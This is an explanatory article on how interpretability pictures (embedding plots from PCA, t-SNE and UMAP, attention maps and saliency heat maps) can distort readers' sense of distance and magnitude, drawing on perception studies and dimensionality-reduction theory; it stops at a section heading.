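# Do embedding plots and attention maps mislead readers about magnitude and distance?

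## What do these pictures draw, and which quantities do they stand for?

Interpretability research studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs, mainly by examining the numbers they compute along the way. A large network computes far too many numbers to read in a table, so researchers turn them into pictures, such as scatter plots of internal vectors, grids of coloured cells, sentences with some words highlighted, or photographs with a coloured patch over part of the scene. These pictures represent numbers as positions or colours, from which readers infer, say, that two inputs are close together or that one word mattered twice as much as another. Whether the inference is right depends on which numbers the picture is based on, how they were transformed and drawn, and how well people read that kind of mark.

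### The quantities inside the network

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for the input or, in a language model, for each token (a word or part of a word). This list, called an activation vector, usually has hundreds or thousands of entries. *iScore* (Coscia, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for inspecting language models that grade students' summaries of textbook passages. Those models represent each token by 768 numbers.

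A feature is a direction in the space of activation vectors, or a single unit of the network, that researchers treat as standing for one property of the input, such as "this text is in French". Single units often respond to several unrelated properties at once, which makes them awkward to interpret. One remedy is the sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that researchers train to rewrite each activation vector *x* as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

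x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here each d is the fixed direction of one feature, and each f is that feature's activation, a number for how strongly the feature is present in this input. Nearly all the f's are zero. The feature's effect on the network's output is a separate quantity, which f alone does not determine.

Attention weights come from the transformer, the design behind most current language models. A transformer contains many attention heads, each of which moves information between tokens. For a given token, the head computes one non-negative weight for every token it can draw on. The weights sum to 1, and the head uses them to mix those tokens' value vectors. Coscia and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether these weights can explain what the model does.

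A saliency score estimates how much one word or pixel influenced the output. Some methods calculate how fast the output would change if the pixel changed slightly. Others delete part of the input and run the model again. Coscia and colleagues' tool, for example, masks a token or a sentence, scores the summary again, and uses the difference as a proxy for the importance of the missing text. With some of their models, removing the first sentence of a summary cut its score by up to 90%.

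### The picture types

An embedding plot is a two- or three-dimensional scatter plot in which each point stands for a high-dimensional vector. Some method has to reduce each vector from, for example, 768 numbers to two or three. Principal component analysis, or PCA, projects the vectors onto the directions in which the data vary most. De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) report in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* that the earliest two-dimensional PCA plot they could find dates from 1960 and shows the shell measurements of 48 turtles. Two newer methods, t-SNE and UMAP, place the points so that near neighbours in the original space stay near on the plot, but they do little to constrain longer distances.

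De Bodt and colleagues also explain that such plots are easy to grasp because people see nearby objects as similar, and objects in separate regions as distinct, without having to reason about it. The authors consider this immediacy both a virtue of the plots and the source of the controversy about them, since a visual impression can be wrong and still hard to dismiss.

An attention map is usually a grid in which each row is a token, each column is a token it can attend to, and the colour of each cell shows the attention weight. The same weights can also be shown by highlighting the text, with a darker background behind words that received more weight. Highlighting can also show saliency scores or feature activations, and readers can't tell from its appearance which quantity it shows. In *iScore*, underlines show the change in score after each edit, on a scale that can run from red for a fall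 to blue for a rise.

An image heat map lays saliency scores over a photograph. Highlighted text and image heat maps of this kind are both saliency maps.

Two other kinds of picture represent a feature in general rather than its response to a particular input. A feature visualisation is an image whose pixels an optimiser has adjusted until a chosen unit or feature responds strongly. Top-activating examples are the real photographs or text excerpts in a collection that activate the feature most. Neither has an axis, so readers cannot tell how strongly the feature responds to an ordinary input unless the author also prints the activations.

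### Distance between vectors

For vectors x and y, four quantities matter here:

- The norm ‖x‖ is the length of x: the square root of the sum of its squared entries.
- The dot product x·y multiplies matching entries and adds up the results.
- The Euclidean distance ‖x − y‖ is the straight-line distance between the two end points.
- The cosine similarity is x·y divided by ‖x‖‖y‖. It is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, and it ignores their norms.

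These measures can disagree completely. Take a = (1, 0), b = (10, 0) and c = (0, 1).

| Pair | Dot product | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| a and c | 0 | 1.41 | 0 |
| b and c | 0 | 10.05 | 0 |

Vectors a and b are identical by cosine similarity, and c is unrelated to both, but a is much closer to c than to b by Euclidean distance. So calling two activation vectors "close" has no clear meaning unless you specify the measure.

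Neither measure is correct in general. Suppose the direction (1, 0) stands for "this text is in French". Then a and b both have this property, but b has it ten times as strongly. Cosine similarity measures whether two inputs share their properties and discards the strength. Euclidean distance keeps the strength but mixes differences of strength with differences of kind, so a weak example of one property can be closer to a weak example of another than to a strong example of the same property. The dot product makes a more "similar" to b than to itself, because a·b is 10 and a·a is only 1.

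The disagreement between distance and cosine disappears when all the vectors have norm 1, because then

‖x − y‖² = 2 − 2 cos(x, y)

and both measures rank every pair in the same order. Scaling the vectors to norm 1 before plotting is therefore a real choice with visible results. In the example it moves b on top of a.

An embedding plot doesn't show which distance measure the method used to place the points. Readers see Euclidean distance on the page regardless. Two points that appear close together may represent vectors whose norms differ by a factor of ten.

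### How accurately people read marks

A visual channel is the property of a mark that carries a number: its position, length, area, brightness and so on. The standard account of how well people read the various channels comes from two statisticians at Bell Laboratories, Cleveland and McGill (1984), in *Graphical Perception*, who proposed this order from most to least accurate:

1. position along a common scale
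2. position along scales that do not line up
3. length, direction and angle
4. area
5. volume and curvature
6. shading and colour saturation

Their experiments tested only the upper part of the list. Participants saw a chart with two marked bars or segments and judged, quickly and by eye, what percentage the smaller was of the larger. Each of the two experiments had 51 usable participants. Position judgements were 1.4 to 2.5 times as accurate as length judgements, depending on the layout, and 1.96 times as accurate as angle judgements in pie charts. Judgements were also less accurate when the two marks were further apart.

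For the lower ranks, Cleveland and McGill drew on psychophysics, the study of how physical magnitudes relate to perceived ones. Perceived size p tends to follow a power law, p = k·aᵅ, where a is the actual size. The exponent α is near 1 for length, smaller for area and smaller still for volume. When α is below 1, large ratios look smaller than they are. *An experiment in graphical perception* later tested area among six kinds of judgement and ranked it last, behind position, length, and angle and slope.

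Heer and Bostock (2010), in *Crowdsourcing Graphical Perception*, repeated the original task with online workers, 50 for each chart, and added circles and rectangles. People again judged position more accurately than length, though the gap was smaller than in the laboratory, and they judged area less accurately than angle. The luminance experiment asked people to set the faintness of gridlines, so it did not test how well they read a value from a shade. In 2021, McColeman, Yang and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Ranks of Visual Channels*, still knew of no measured error for judging the ratio between two luminances. Much of the case against heat maps rests on the low rank of shading, which was for a long time expert opinion.

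Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Channel Effectiveness*, have since measured something close to it. They showed 105 people a reference display of the full range, then single marks with no axes or labels, and asked for each value as a percentage of the maximum. Luminance had the largest error of the channels in their main comparison, and area the next largest. Converted from the study's logarithmic scale, the typical error was about 21 percentage points for luminance, 19 for area and 11 for length. Random answers would have given about 27, so people read shades only modestly better than by guessing, at least for a single patch without a colour bar. Colour saturation, at about 15 points, did better than area, contrary to the 1984 order. The participants used their own uncalibrated screens and gave only two estimates per channel, so the exact gaps between the colour channels are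 less reliable than the broad gap between colour and length.

The errors for area followed a pattern, which Lee and colleagues fitted with an exponent of 0.424. At that exponent, people read a square covering a quarter of the maximum area as about 56% of it. They may be judging the square's side length rather than its area, which would give 50%. A designer can in principle correct for this kind of bias. The same fit hardly reduced the errors for luminance.

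Reda, Sharma and colleagues (2026) would say that such a ranking does not carry over far to the pictures of interpretability research. In *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends*, they argue that people rarely decode single marks. On their account, hardly anyone looking at a scatter plot wants the value of one point. People take in the shape of the whole cloud, which depends on the data and on small details such as whether the dots are filled or outlined. Some evidence supports this view. When McColeman and colleagues showed people two, four or eight values for three quarters of a second and had them redraw the values from memory, the classic order did not hold, even for two values, and the number of values mattered far more than the channel. Lee and colleagues found that area, which is poor for estimating amounts, gave the highest detection rate when people had to spot an odd mark at a glance, though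 they suspect that their stimuli contributed to this result.

These results limit the ranking but don't overturn it. Redrawing a chart from memory is a different task from reading one that stays in view. The ranking also concerns judgements of amount, so it doesn't cover a reader who only notices that one cell of an attention map is darker than the rest or points to a dark diagonal stripe. It does cover a reader who says that one word received twice the attention of another, and that reader is judging the amount from darkness, a channel near the bottom of the ranking.

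The two kinds of task can also interfere with each other. On a map of American murder rates by state, Cleveland and McGill noticed that neighbouring states seemed to form distinct blocks, partly because the eye could not tell similar shades apart. The same could happen on an attention map, where a block of cells that look the same colour may have quite different weights.

Embedding plots use position, the visual channel people read most accurately, so readers should be fairly good at seeing where the points are. Judging the distance between two points that aren't aligned horizontally or vertically is closer to judging a length, which is somewhat harder but still much easier than judging a shade. So if embedding plots mislead readers, it is probably mostly because of how the points got their positions.

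### From the model to the reader

*Surfacing Visualization Mirages* (2020) treats a chart as the result of a series of choices and traces each mistaken impression to the step where the error came in. Four steps are enough for the pictures here: compute, rescale, draw and judge.

In an invented example, an attention head gives four tokens weights of 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22. The plotting code stretches these weights to fill the colour scale by subtracting the smallest and dividing by the range, so the second token's 0.26 becomes (0.26 − 0.22) / (0.28 − 0.22), or 0.67, and its cell is two thirds of the way from white to dark blue. The reader sees a medium blue cell next to a dark one and judges that the second token mattered clearly less than the first, though it received 93% as much weight. The fourth token received 79% as much weight as the first, but its cell is white, so the head appears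 to have ignored it.

Three separate failures can occur along this chain.

A picture can show the **wrong quantity** for the reader's question. An attention weight alone doesn't show how much a token changed the model's answer, because the effect also depends on the value vectors. This error comes from the choice of quantity, so it remains even if the picture is drawn accurately and read correctly. Treating cosine similarity as a measure of strength is the same kind of mistake.

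In an **altering drawing**, the quantity is the right one, but rescaling or drawing changes the relations between its values. Stretching, for example, changed a ratio of 0.93 to 0.67. Reducing 768 dimensions to two also changes the relations between distances, because no flat arrangement can preserve them all.

A **misjudged mark** is drawn accurately, but the reader misreads it. With a typical error of 21 percentage points, a reader could take a shade that stands for 67% to mean 46% or 88%.

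These failures are worth separating because they need different evidence and different repairs. An experiment on readers can show that they misjudge a mark, but it takes an experiment on the network to show that attention weights were the wrong thing to plot. A better colour scale does not fix a picture of the wrong quantity. One picture can also have more than one of these failures, as the invented example does.

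The table below shows what each type of picture encodes and what readers may be tempted to infer from it. The last column does not measure how often readers make that inference.

| Picture | Visual channel | Quantity it encodes | Quantity readers tend to infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding plot by PCA | Position | Coordinates along the two or three directions in which the data vary most | Distance between the full activation vectors |
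| Embedding plot by t-SNE or UMAP | Position | Which vectors are near neighbours | How different any two points or groups are |
| Attention map | Lightness or saturation of a cell | Attention weight, often after rescaling | How much one token affected the output |
| Highlighted text | Colour behind or beneath a word | Attention weight, saliency score or feature activation | How important the word was to the answer |
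| Image heat map | Colour over a region | Saliency score, often rescaled within each image | How much the region contributed to the decision, on a scale shared by all images |
| Feature visualisation | None for magnitude; shapes and textures only | An input that makes the feature respond strongly | What the feature stands for, and how strongly it acts on ordinary inputs |
| Top-activating examples | Selection and order, sometimes shading | The inputs with the highest activations | What usually sets the feature off |

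## What does distance mean on a t-SNE or UMAP plot?

t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) and UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) keep near neighbours near and discard most other information about distance, partly by design and partly because a flat page has no room for it.

### What fits on a flat page

In a plane, at most three points can all be the same distance from one another, forming an equilateral triangle. Each added dimension allows one more point. *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (van der Maaten and Hinton, 2008), which introduced the method, gives the example of 11 equidistant points, which fit in ten dimensions but cannot be drawn faithfully in two.

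With more points the distortion has to grow, and a short argument gives a minimum for it. Suppose that 200 vectors all lie exactly 1 apart, and that a plot must keep every two of them at least 1 apart. Put a disc of radius ½ around each point on the plot. The discs can't overlap, because their centres are at least 1 apart, so together they cover an area of 200 × π/4. Now let D be the largest distance between any two points on the plot. The shape made up of all the discs is at most D + 1 across, and no shape of that width has a larger area than a circle of diameter D + 1. So

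200 × π/4 ≤ π(D + 1)²/4, which gives D ≥ √200 − 1 ≈ 13.1

At least one pair is therefore drawn 13 times as far apart as the minimum spacing allowed between points, even though all pairs are equally far apart in the data. This is true of any method that draws the points separately. For 5,000 points, the factor is about 70.

The usual defence is that a plot doesn't have to preserve every distance, as long as neighbours stay close and other points stay further away. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* (Snoeck, Bergam and Verma, 2025) asks how many dimensions a plot needs to meet this weaker requirement. It treats the data as a graph, with a line between each pair of neighbours. A plot preserves the graph if, for some radius r, neighbours always lie less than r apart and non-neighbours at least αr apart. With α = 1, a reader could find any point's neighbours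 by drawing a circle of radius r around it. With a smaller α, some non-neighbours may lie closer together than some neighbours.

A single well-connected point can make this impossible. Take a point with six neighbours, no two of which are neighbours of each other. With α = 1, all six must lie within r of the central point but at least r from one another, and a plane has room for only five such points. Snoeck and colleagues prove that congestion of this kind is typical. For all but a vanishing fraction of the possible graphs on n points, the number of dimensions has to grow in proportion to log n, whatever kind of space one uses and even if α is small. In ordinary Euclidean space with α = 1, the requirement is far steeper: at least n/15 − ¼, or about 13 for 200 points. (They measure dimension by how many half-sized balls it takes to cover a ball, which gives the plane a value of 3.)

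The theorem rules out any general guarantee for flat plots, but it doesn't measure the distortion in a particular one. "Almost all graphs" refers to graphs typical of those produced by chance. Real data are more orderly, since two points that share a neighbour are often neighbours themselves. The logarithmic bound also grows slowly. With α = 1, its explicit form passes the plane's value of 3 only above about a million points. Snoeck and colleagues leave open what share of a real dataset's neighbourhoods a flat plot can preserve. They also limit their claim to local neighbourhoods, not the overall division into clusters.

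### How t-SNE places the points

t-SNE doesn't compare distances in the data with distances on the page directly. It converts both into affinities, which are numbers for how strongly two points count as neighbours, and then moves the points until the two sets of affinities match as well as possible.

For a point xᵢ in the data, the affinity towards another point xⱼ is

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

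where the sum runs over all points except xᵢ, so that the affinities of each point add up to 1. The top line falls off very fast. It is 0.61 at a distance of one σ, 0.011 at three and about 0.000004 at five. Beyond that, a point that is far away and a point that is extremely far away both have an affinity of practically zero.

The bandwidth σᵢ differs from point to point. The user chooses a single perplexity for the whole plot, and the algorithm searches for the σᵢ that gives each point that perplexity. Van der Maaten and Hinton describe perplexity as a smooth measure of the effective number of neighbours and give 5 to 50 as typical values. It equals 2 to the power H, where H is the entropy of the point's affinities in bits, so a point with equal affinity to 30 others and none to the rest has a perplexity of 30. After finding the bandwidths, the algorithm averages the two directions, pᵢⱼ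 = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n, so that each pair has a single affinity.

On the page, t-SNE uses a different curve. For points yᵢ and yⱼ,

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / (the sum of the same expression over all pairs)

This curve has a heavier tail, so it falls off much more slowly. Van der Maaten and Hinton chose it because of what they call the crowding problem. Doubling the radius of a ball in ten dimensions multiplies its volume by 1,024, while doubling the radius of a disc multiplies its area by only 4. A point may therefore have far more points at a moderate distance from it than can fit at that distance on the page. With the heavy tail, t-SNE can place them further out without a penalty.

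The effect on distance is easy to calculate if one ignores the sums that scale each set of affinities. A pair's two affinities then match when the page distance is √(exp(d²/2σ²) − 1), where d is the distance in the data:

| Distance in the data, in units of σ | Matching distance on the page |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 9.4 |
| 4 | 55 |

As points get farther apart in the data, equal increases in distance become rapidly growing increases on the plot. No plot can match the ideal distance for every pair at once, so the plotted distances are a compromise, but the method itself tends to widen gaps.

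What t-SNE minimises is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the mismatch between two sets of probabilities:

C = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

The loss weights each pair by its affinity in the data, pᵢⱼ. If two close neighbours end up far apart on the page, pᵢⱼ is large and qᵢⱼ is small, which adds a lot to the loss. If two distant points end up close together, they raise the loss only slightly and indirectly, because their qᵢⱼ takes up some of the total available to other pairs. The loss therefore strongly favours keeping two clusters apart but depends very little on how wide the gap between them is. Before scaling, qᵢⱼ is 0.0025 for a pair drawn 20 units apart and 0.0006 for a pair drawn 40 apart, compared with 0.5 for neighbours drawn 1 apart. The push between two distant points falls off with roughly the cube of their separation.

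### How UMAP differs

McInnes, Healy and Melville published UMAP in 2018. It starts by finding each point's k nearest neighbours, with k = 15 as the usual default, and it ignores all longer distances from then on. If ρᵢ is the distance from xᵢ to its nearest neighbour, then the weight of the link from xᵢ to another neighbour xⱼ is

w(j|i) = exp(−(‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ − ρᵢ) / σᵢ)

The nearest neighbour always has a weight of 1, and UMAP sets σᵢ so that the k weights add up to log₂ k. Each link has a weight in each direction, a and b, which UMAP merges into one weight, a + b − ab, that is high if either is high. It then moves the points on the page in many small steps. Linked points attract each other in proportion to the weight of their link. Randomly chosen pairs repel each other with a force that fades with distance.

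Working from so few links has advantages. *Parametric UMAP embeddings for representation and semi-supervised learning* (2020) points out that such methods need less computation than those that try to preserve all distances, and that they show structure the others lose, such as the separate groups for each digit in a collection of handwritten numerals. But the graph does not record how far apart two unlinked groups were.

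Both methods also hide how tightly packed a cluster is. In t-SNE, suppose that one cluster has points about 1 apart and another has the same shape but with points about 10 apart. If the clusters are far from each other, the perplexity search gives the looser one bandwidths ten times as large, the tens cancel in the exponent, and both end up with the same affinities. In UMAP the subtraction of ρᵢ does part of the work. A point whose three nearest neighbours lie at distances 1, 2 and 3 gets exactly the same weights as one whose neighbours lie at 10, 11 and 12, because after subtraction both have 0, 1 and 2. So a large or diffuse blob on either kind of plot is poor evidence that the vectors in it vary more. (Some variants try to keep density.)

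### Where the clusters end up

t-SNE and UMAP both start with an initial layout and adjust it step by step until no small move improves it. Neither method's loss strongly constrains where distant clusters go, so the final layout depends heavily on where the points started.

Kobak and Linderman (2021), in *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP*, showed this while answering a claim that UMAP preserves the overall arrangement of the data better than t-SNE. The comparison behind that claim started t-SNE from random positions but UMAP from Laplacian eigenmaps, a method that calculates a rough layout from the neighbour graph. Kobak and Linderman ran both algorithms with random and informative starts. On 7,000 points from a slightly noisy circle, t-SNE with a random start produced a knot, and UMAP with a random start produced a torn, tangled web.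 Both algorithms drew a circle when they had an informative start (PCA for t-SNE, Laplacian eigenmaps for UMAP).

They then repeated the original comparison on three datasets of 320,000 to 820,000 biological cells each. They measured how strongly distances in the data correlated with distances on the plot, and how closely the positions agreed when the algorithm ran on a random part of the data.

| Method and starting layout | Correlation of distances, three datasets | Agreement between runs, three datasets |
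|---|---|---|
| UMAP, Laplacian eigenmaps | 0.70, 0.57, 0.30 | 0.94, 0.98, 0.49 |
| UMAP, random | 0.41, 0.38, 0.14 | 0.24, 0.21, 0.22 |
| t-SNE, PCA | 0.59, 0.66, 0.28 | 0.95, 0.98, 0.92 |
| t-SNE, random | 0.32, 0.36, 0.18 | 0.29, 0.33, 0.06 |

The choice of start mattered more than the choice of algorithm, but even the informative starts don't make distances on the plot reliable. The best correlation in the table is 0.70, so a straight-line relation accounts for about half of the variation in plotted distance. Getting the same layout on every run shows that the procedure is stable, but the layout can still be wrong. On the third dataset, t-SNE with a PCA start gave almost the same layout each time, yet its distances correlated with the real ones at only 0.28.

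*UMAP Is Spectral Clustering on the Fuzzy Nearest-Neighbor Graph* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation for these results. According to its analysis, the eigenmap start is already close to the best solution of a simplified version of UMAP's loss, and the later updates, which act on one link at a time, only refine it locally and can't create an overall arrangement from a random start. But in the examples in *Generalizable Spectral Embedding with an Application to UMAP* (2025), UMAP lost the overall structure of curved data when it started from PCA and kept it when it started from the neighbour graph. The starting positions also mattered in *ActUp* (2023), where neither t-SNE nor UMAP could unroll a sheet rolled up in three dimensions after a random start.

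Raising the perplexity is another way to bring in longer distances, but papers disagree about how well it works. *Towards a comprehensive visualization of structure in data* (2021) argues that t-SNE captures overall structure well if the perplexity is large enough. In its example, the complete structure began to appear only when the perplexity exceeded 30% of the number of points. For 10,000 points that would be a perplexity of 3,000, compared with the usual 5 to 50. *Understanding How Dimension Reduction Tools Work* (2020) found no obvious setting that moves t-SNE or UMAP smoothly from local to overall structure, and it warns that t-SNE is very sensitive to perplexity and can produce spurious clusters. Few published plots use a perplexity anywhere near 30% of the number of points, so the 2021 result applies to few of the plots readers see.

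### Adding a constant to every squared distance

A weak constraint on long distances is a matter of degree. t-SNE also has an exact blind spot, which takes only a line of algebra to derive. Add the same constant c to every squared distance in the data. The affinity becomes

exp(−(‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² + c) / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−(‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² + c) / 2σᵢ²)

The factor exp(−c/2σᵢ²) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. The affinities and their entropies are therefore unchanged for every σᵢ, and the perplexity search finds the same bandwidths. Given the same starting layout, t-SNE then produces the same plot.

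A set of vectors with these new distances always exists. We can construct one by giving each point a new axis of its own and moving the point √(c/2) along it. Any two points then differ by √(c/2) on two of the new axes, which adds c/2 + c/2 = c to their squared distance.

Suppose that the squared distance is 1 between points in the same cluster and 9 between points in different clusters. The distance between clusters is then 3 times the distance within them. Adding 99 to every squared distance gives 100 and 108, so the distances become 10 and about 10.4, and the ratio falls to about 1.04. All the points are now almost equidistant, but the plot hasn't changed.

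Independent noise in many dimensions has nearly this effect. If every entry of every vector contains a small random error, the errors add nearly the same amount to each squared distance, because that amount is the sum of many small terms. With normally distributed noise in D dimensions, the amount varies between pairs by a fraction of about √(2/D). If the noise adds 99 on average, the amount would vary by about 5 in 768 dimensions and by 1.4 in 10,000, so 100 and 108 would be hard to distinguish in 768 dimensions but easy to distinguish in 10,000.

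This can be useful when the constant comes from measurement noise, because the researcher then cares about the unshifted distances, and t-SNE in effect recovers them. But the plot can't show how different two groups of vectors are as they stand, because it would look the same for a ratio of 3 and a ratio of 1.04. In the terms used for the other pictures, it is an altering drawing, and a reader who has only the plot can't undo the alteration.

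UMAP subtracts from plain distances instead of squared ones, so it doesn't share the exact property, but adding a constant to every plain distance leaves its weights unchanged.

### False clusters, lost clusters and hidden outliers

Lee and Verleysen studied this invariance in 2011 and 2014. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) used it in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* to prove theorems about what a t-SNE plot can't show. They measure how strongly data is clustered by the silhouette score. For each point, let a be the average distance to the other points in its cluster and b the average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. The score is (b − a) / max(a, b), averaged over all points. It is near 1 for tight, well-separated clusters and near 0 for clusters with no margin between them. In the example above, it falls from 0.67 to 0.04.

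Their main theorem applies to any dataset divided into clusters, provided its silhouette score is defined. For any fraction ε between 0 and 1, there is another dataset, which they call an impostor, whose silhouette score is ε times the original's and for which t-SNE has exactly the same possible final layouts at every perplexity. They construct the impostor by shrinking all the distances and adding a constant to their squares. So even a plot with a perfect silhouette score of 1 could have come from data with a score as close to 0 as one likes.

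They built such an impostor for PBMC3k, a widely used dataset of 2,638 blood cells, each described by 50 numbers. The two t-SNE plots were practically indistinguishable, but a colour grid of all pairwise distances showed much weaker clusters in the impostor. The two UMAP plots also looked broadly similar, though the clusters were in different positions.

An exact impostor needs almost as many dimensions as there are points, so 5,000 activation vectors of 768 numbers each could not form one. An approximate impostor can have fewer dimensions, as the noise example shows. Bergam and colleagues also tested reducing the data with PCA first, as many researchers do before running t-SNE. The invariance was no longer exact, but inputs with very different cluster strengths still produced similar plots.

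Bergam and colleagues started with 200 points all exactly 1 apart, as in the area argument, and changed the squared distances by no more than about 1%. Depending on the changes, t-SNE produced strikingly different plots. They prove that t-SNE can produce every layout it can produce from any data from almost equidistant points as well. A flat plot can't show so many points as equidistant, so t-SNE magnifies the tiny differences between their distances. UMAP was also extremely unstable on the same data. High-dimensional data are often close to equidistant, which makes the experiment less artificial.

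Real clusters can also disappear. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two separate normal distributions in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE correctly showed two clusters. When they added one point at the average of all the others, the clusters vanished from the t-SNE plot, while a PCA plot of the same data barely changed. When points are nearly equidistant, their average is only about 0.7 times as far from each point as the points are from one another, so it becomes the nearest neighbour of almost all of them. Each point's affinity then shifts towards this common neighbour and away from its own cluster. The effect persisted with 5,000 points. A single added point had less effect on UMAP, but several changed the shape of its clusters considerably.

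Few datasets contain such a point by accident, though a researcher who adds an average vector to a plot for reference would create one. Bergam and colleagues also tried a less extreme case with 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, which a language model had turned into vectors of 1,024 numbers. Adding 220 points chosen to sit between the topics roughly halved the silhouette score of the original articles on the t-SNE plot. Because they chose these points to do damage, the result shows that t-SNE has a weakness but not how often ordinary data trigger it.

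t-SNE's treatment of outliers is a more everyday problem. When Bergam and colleagues added 1,100 distant outliers to the news articles, the plot absorbed them without damage to the clusters, and a reader would have had no idea how far away they were. Their theorem puts a ceiling on this. However extreme an outlier is in the data, the empty strip between it and the rest of the plot can be at most about 3.3 times as wide as the rest of the plot (or 3.3 units, if the rest is less than 1 unit across). In practice the factor seldom passed 0.2.

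t-SNE places outliers close to other points because of a deliberate choice in its original design. Van der Maaten and Hinton noticed that with one bandwidth for all points, an outlier would have almost no affinity to any other point, so its position on the plot would be arbitrary. They averaged the affinities so that each point's total is at least 1/(2n), where n is the number of points. This gives an outlier a definite position but places it near other points, because only points close together on the plot have enough affinity to make up that total. On a sample of 5,050 card transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the frauds apart from the rest, while t-SNE mixed them in. UMAP tended to place outliers even deeper inside clusters.

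Despite these results, a cluster on the plot can reflect a real pattern in who is near whom, even if near points are only slightly closer than far ones. Adding a constant doesn't change the order of the distances, so each point in an impostor has the same nearest neighbours, in the same order, as in the original. Linderman and Steinerberger (2019) and Arora and colleagues (2018) proved that t-SNE will display round, sufficiently well-separated clusters if the data contain them. Those proofs remain valid, but clusters on the plot don't establish that the data contain such clusters. The proofs' conditions are also demanding. Bergam and colleagues cite work by Yang and colleagues (2021) on real datasets that are well clustered but don't meet the conditions, and that t-SNE doesn't display faithfully even after reasonable tuning.

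### Should researchers use these plots at all?

Biologists have argued about this the most, because t-SNE and UMAP plots are very common in single-cell research. The best-known criticism is *The specious art of single-cell genomics* by Chari and Pachter (2023). According to Bergam and colleagues' summary, Chari and Pachter gave systematic evidence from cell data that both methods heavily distort distances and often misrepresent clusters and even the neighbourhoods that the methods are meant to preserve.

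In *Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers*, Irizarry (2024) objects to publishing UMAP plots, though he considers UMAP a powerful tool for exploration. He drew 100 points from a single normal distribution with three correlated variables, and UMAP split them into separate groups. The plot looked different when he repeated the exercise, but he drew new points each time, so some of the change came from the data rather than from UMAP.

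Irizarry's example with real data is more convincing. He was responding to a UMAP plot in a prominent paper on the genetics of the United States population, where clusters seemed to match racial and ethnic categories. He ran UMAP on the genotypes of Puerto Ricans and African Americans, together with British, Spanish and Nigerian samples to represent their European and West African ancestry. The American groups formed two distinct clusters, which a reader could easily have labelled "Hispanic" and "Black". In a PCA plot of the same genotypes, the American groups were spread out between the European and West African samples with no clear break, which fits what is known about mixed ancestry. UMAP had at least exaggerated the division between the groups.

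Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) defend the plots as useful in practice, and de Bodt and colleagues make the fullest case for using them carefully. They compare an embedding to a microscope, which shows things nobody had thought to look for. Their own plots revealed clusters of retracted papers in a collection of abstracts and a common precursor of two cell types. Such plots can also reveal wrong labels, duplicated samples and differences between laboratory batches. The review adds that clustering algorithms, which attract much less criticism, arguably distort more, because they force every point into one of a few groups and discard its position.

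In these cases, a plot led to something that other evidence could confirm, but we can't tell from them how many false leads there were. McInnes, one of the creators of UMAP, and Kobak, who has long worked on both methods, co-wrote the review, so its defence comes from experts with some attachment to the tools. The critics' examples have a similar limit, since one misleading plot doesn't show that a typical plot misleads.

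The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. De Bodt and colleagues want researchers to use other methods to check any pattern they see in a plot, and Irizarry does not object to plots that stay in the laboratory. They disagree about publishing the plots. De Bodt and colleagues argue that publication makes research more transparent, because readers rarely download the data and an embedding at least lets them inspect its structure. Irizarry doubts that most readers know what the method does to distances, and a plot may mislead those who don't.

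The impostor experiment supports Irizarry on this point, at least where a paper's claim depends on how separate the groups are, because a reader can't check that from the plot. But a paper can keep the plot and print beside it the silhouette score of the original vectors or a grid of their pairwise distances. Either one would expose the PBMC3k impostor immediately.

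## Can distances on a PCA plot be trusted?

Points that are far apart on a PCA plot are also far apart in the data, but points close together on the plot may be far apart in the data too. Unlike t-SNE and UMAP, PCA follows a fixed geometric rule, so a reader who knows the explained variance can calculate how much distance the plot leaves out on average.

### What the projection keeps

PCA first subtracts the average vector from every vector. The plot's first axis is the unit vector v₁ along which the data vary most, and its second is the unit vector v₂ along which they vary most at right angles to v₁. A centered vector x appears at (v₁·x, v₂·x), and the plot discards the rest of x. This is an orthogonal projection, like a shadow on the floor when the light is directly overhead.

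The discarded part is at right angles to the plot, so Pythagoras's theorem applies to every pair of points:

(true distance)² = (distance on the plot)² + (distance in the discarded directions)²

The last term can't be negative, so PCA never lengthens a distance. Two points 5 apart on the plot are at least 5 apart in the original space, but two points that overlap on the plot could be any distance apart there.

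The explained variance gives the average loss. For any n points, the squared distances between all pairs add up to n times the sum of the squared distances from the average point. This is true both in the original space and on the plot, so n cancels when we divide one total by the other:

mean squared distance on the plot / mean squared true distance = explained variance

If a PCA plot explains 10% of the variance, the root-mean-square distance between points on the plot is √0.10, or about 32%, of its true value. The distance between any single pair of points may be anywhere from zero to its full value.

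Four plots in the review by de Bodt and colleagues show how much the loss varies in practice:

| Data | Explained variance, first two axes | Root-mean-square distance kept |
|---|---|---|
| Human genotypes | 5.8% | 24% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs, as vectors of 768 numbers | 6.6% | 26% |
| Cells from primate brain organoids | 48.9% | 70% |
| Cells from mouse cortex | 49.1% | 70% |

An earlier step had already reduced tens of thousands of genes to 50 numbers per cell. The percentages for the cells look better partly because they refer only to those 50 numbers.

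The genotype plot shows 3,450 people from 26 populations, with 54,000 genetic variants for each person. Its axes make sense, since people with African, European, South Asian and East Asian ancestry lie at the ends. But some populations that overlap on the plot separate only along the third axis, so a reader would be wrong to take the overlap for genetic similarity.

### Comparing distances on the same plot

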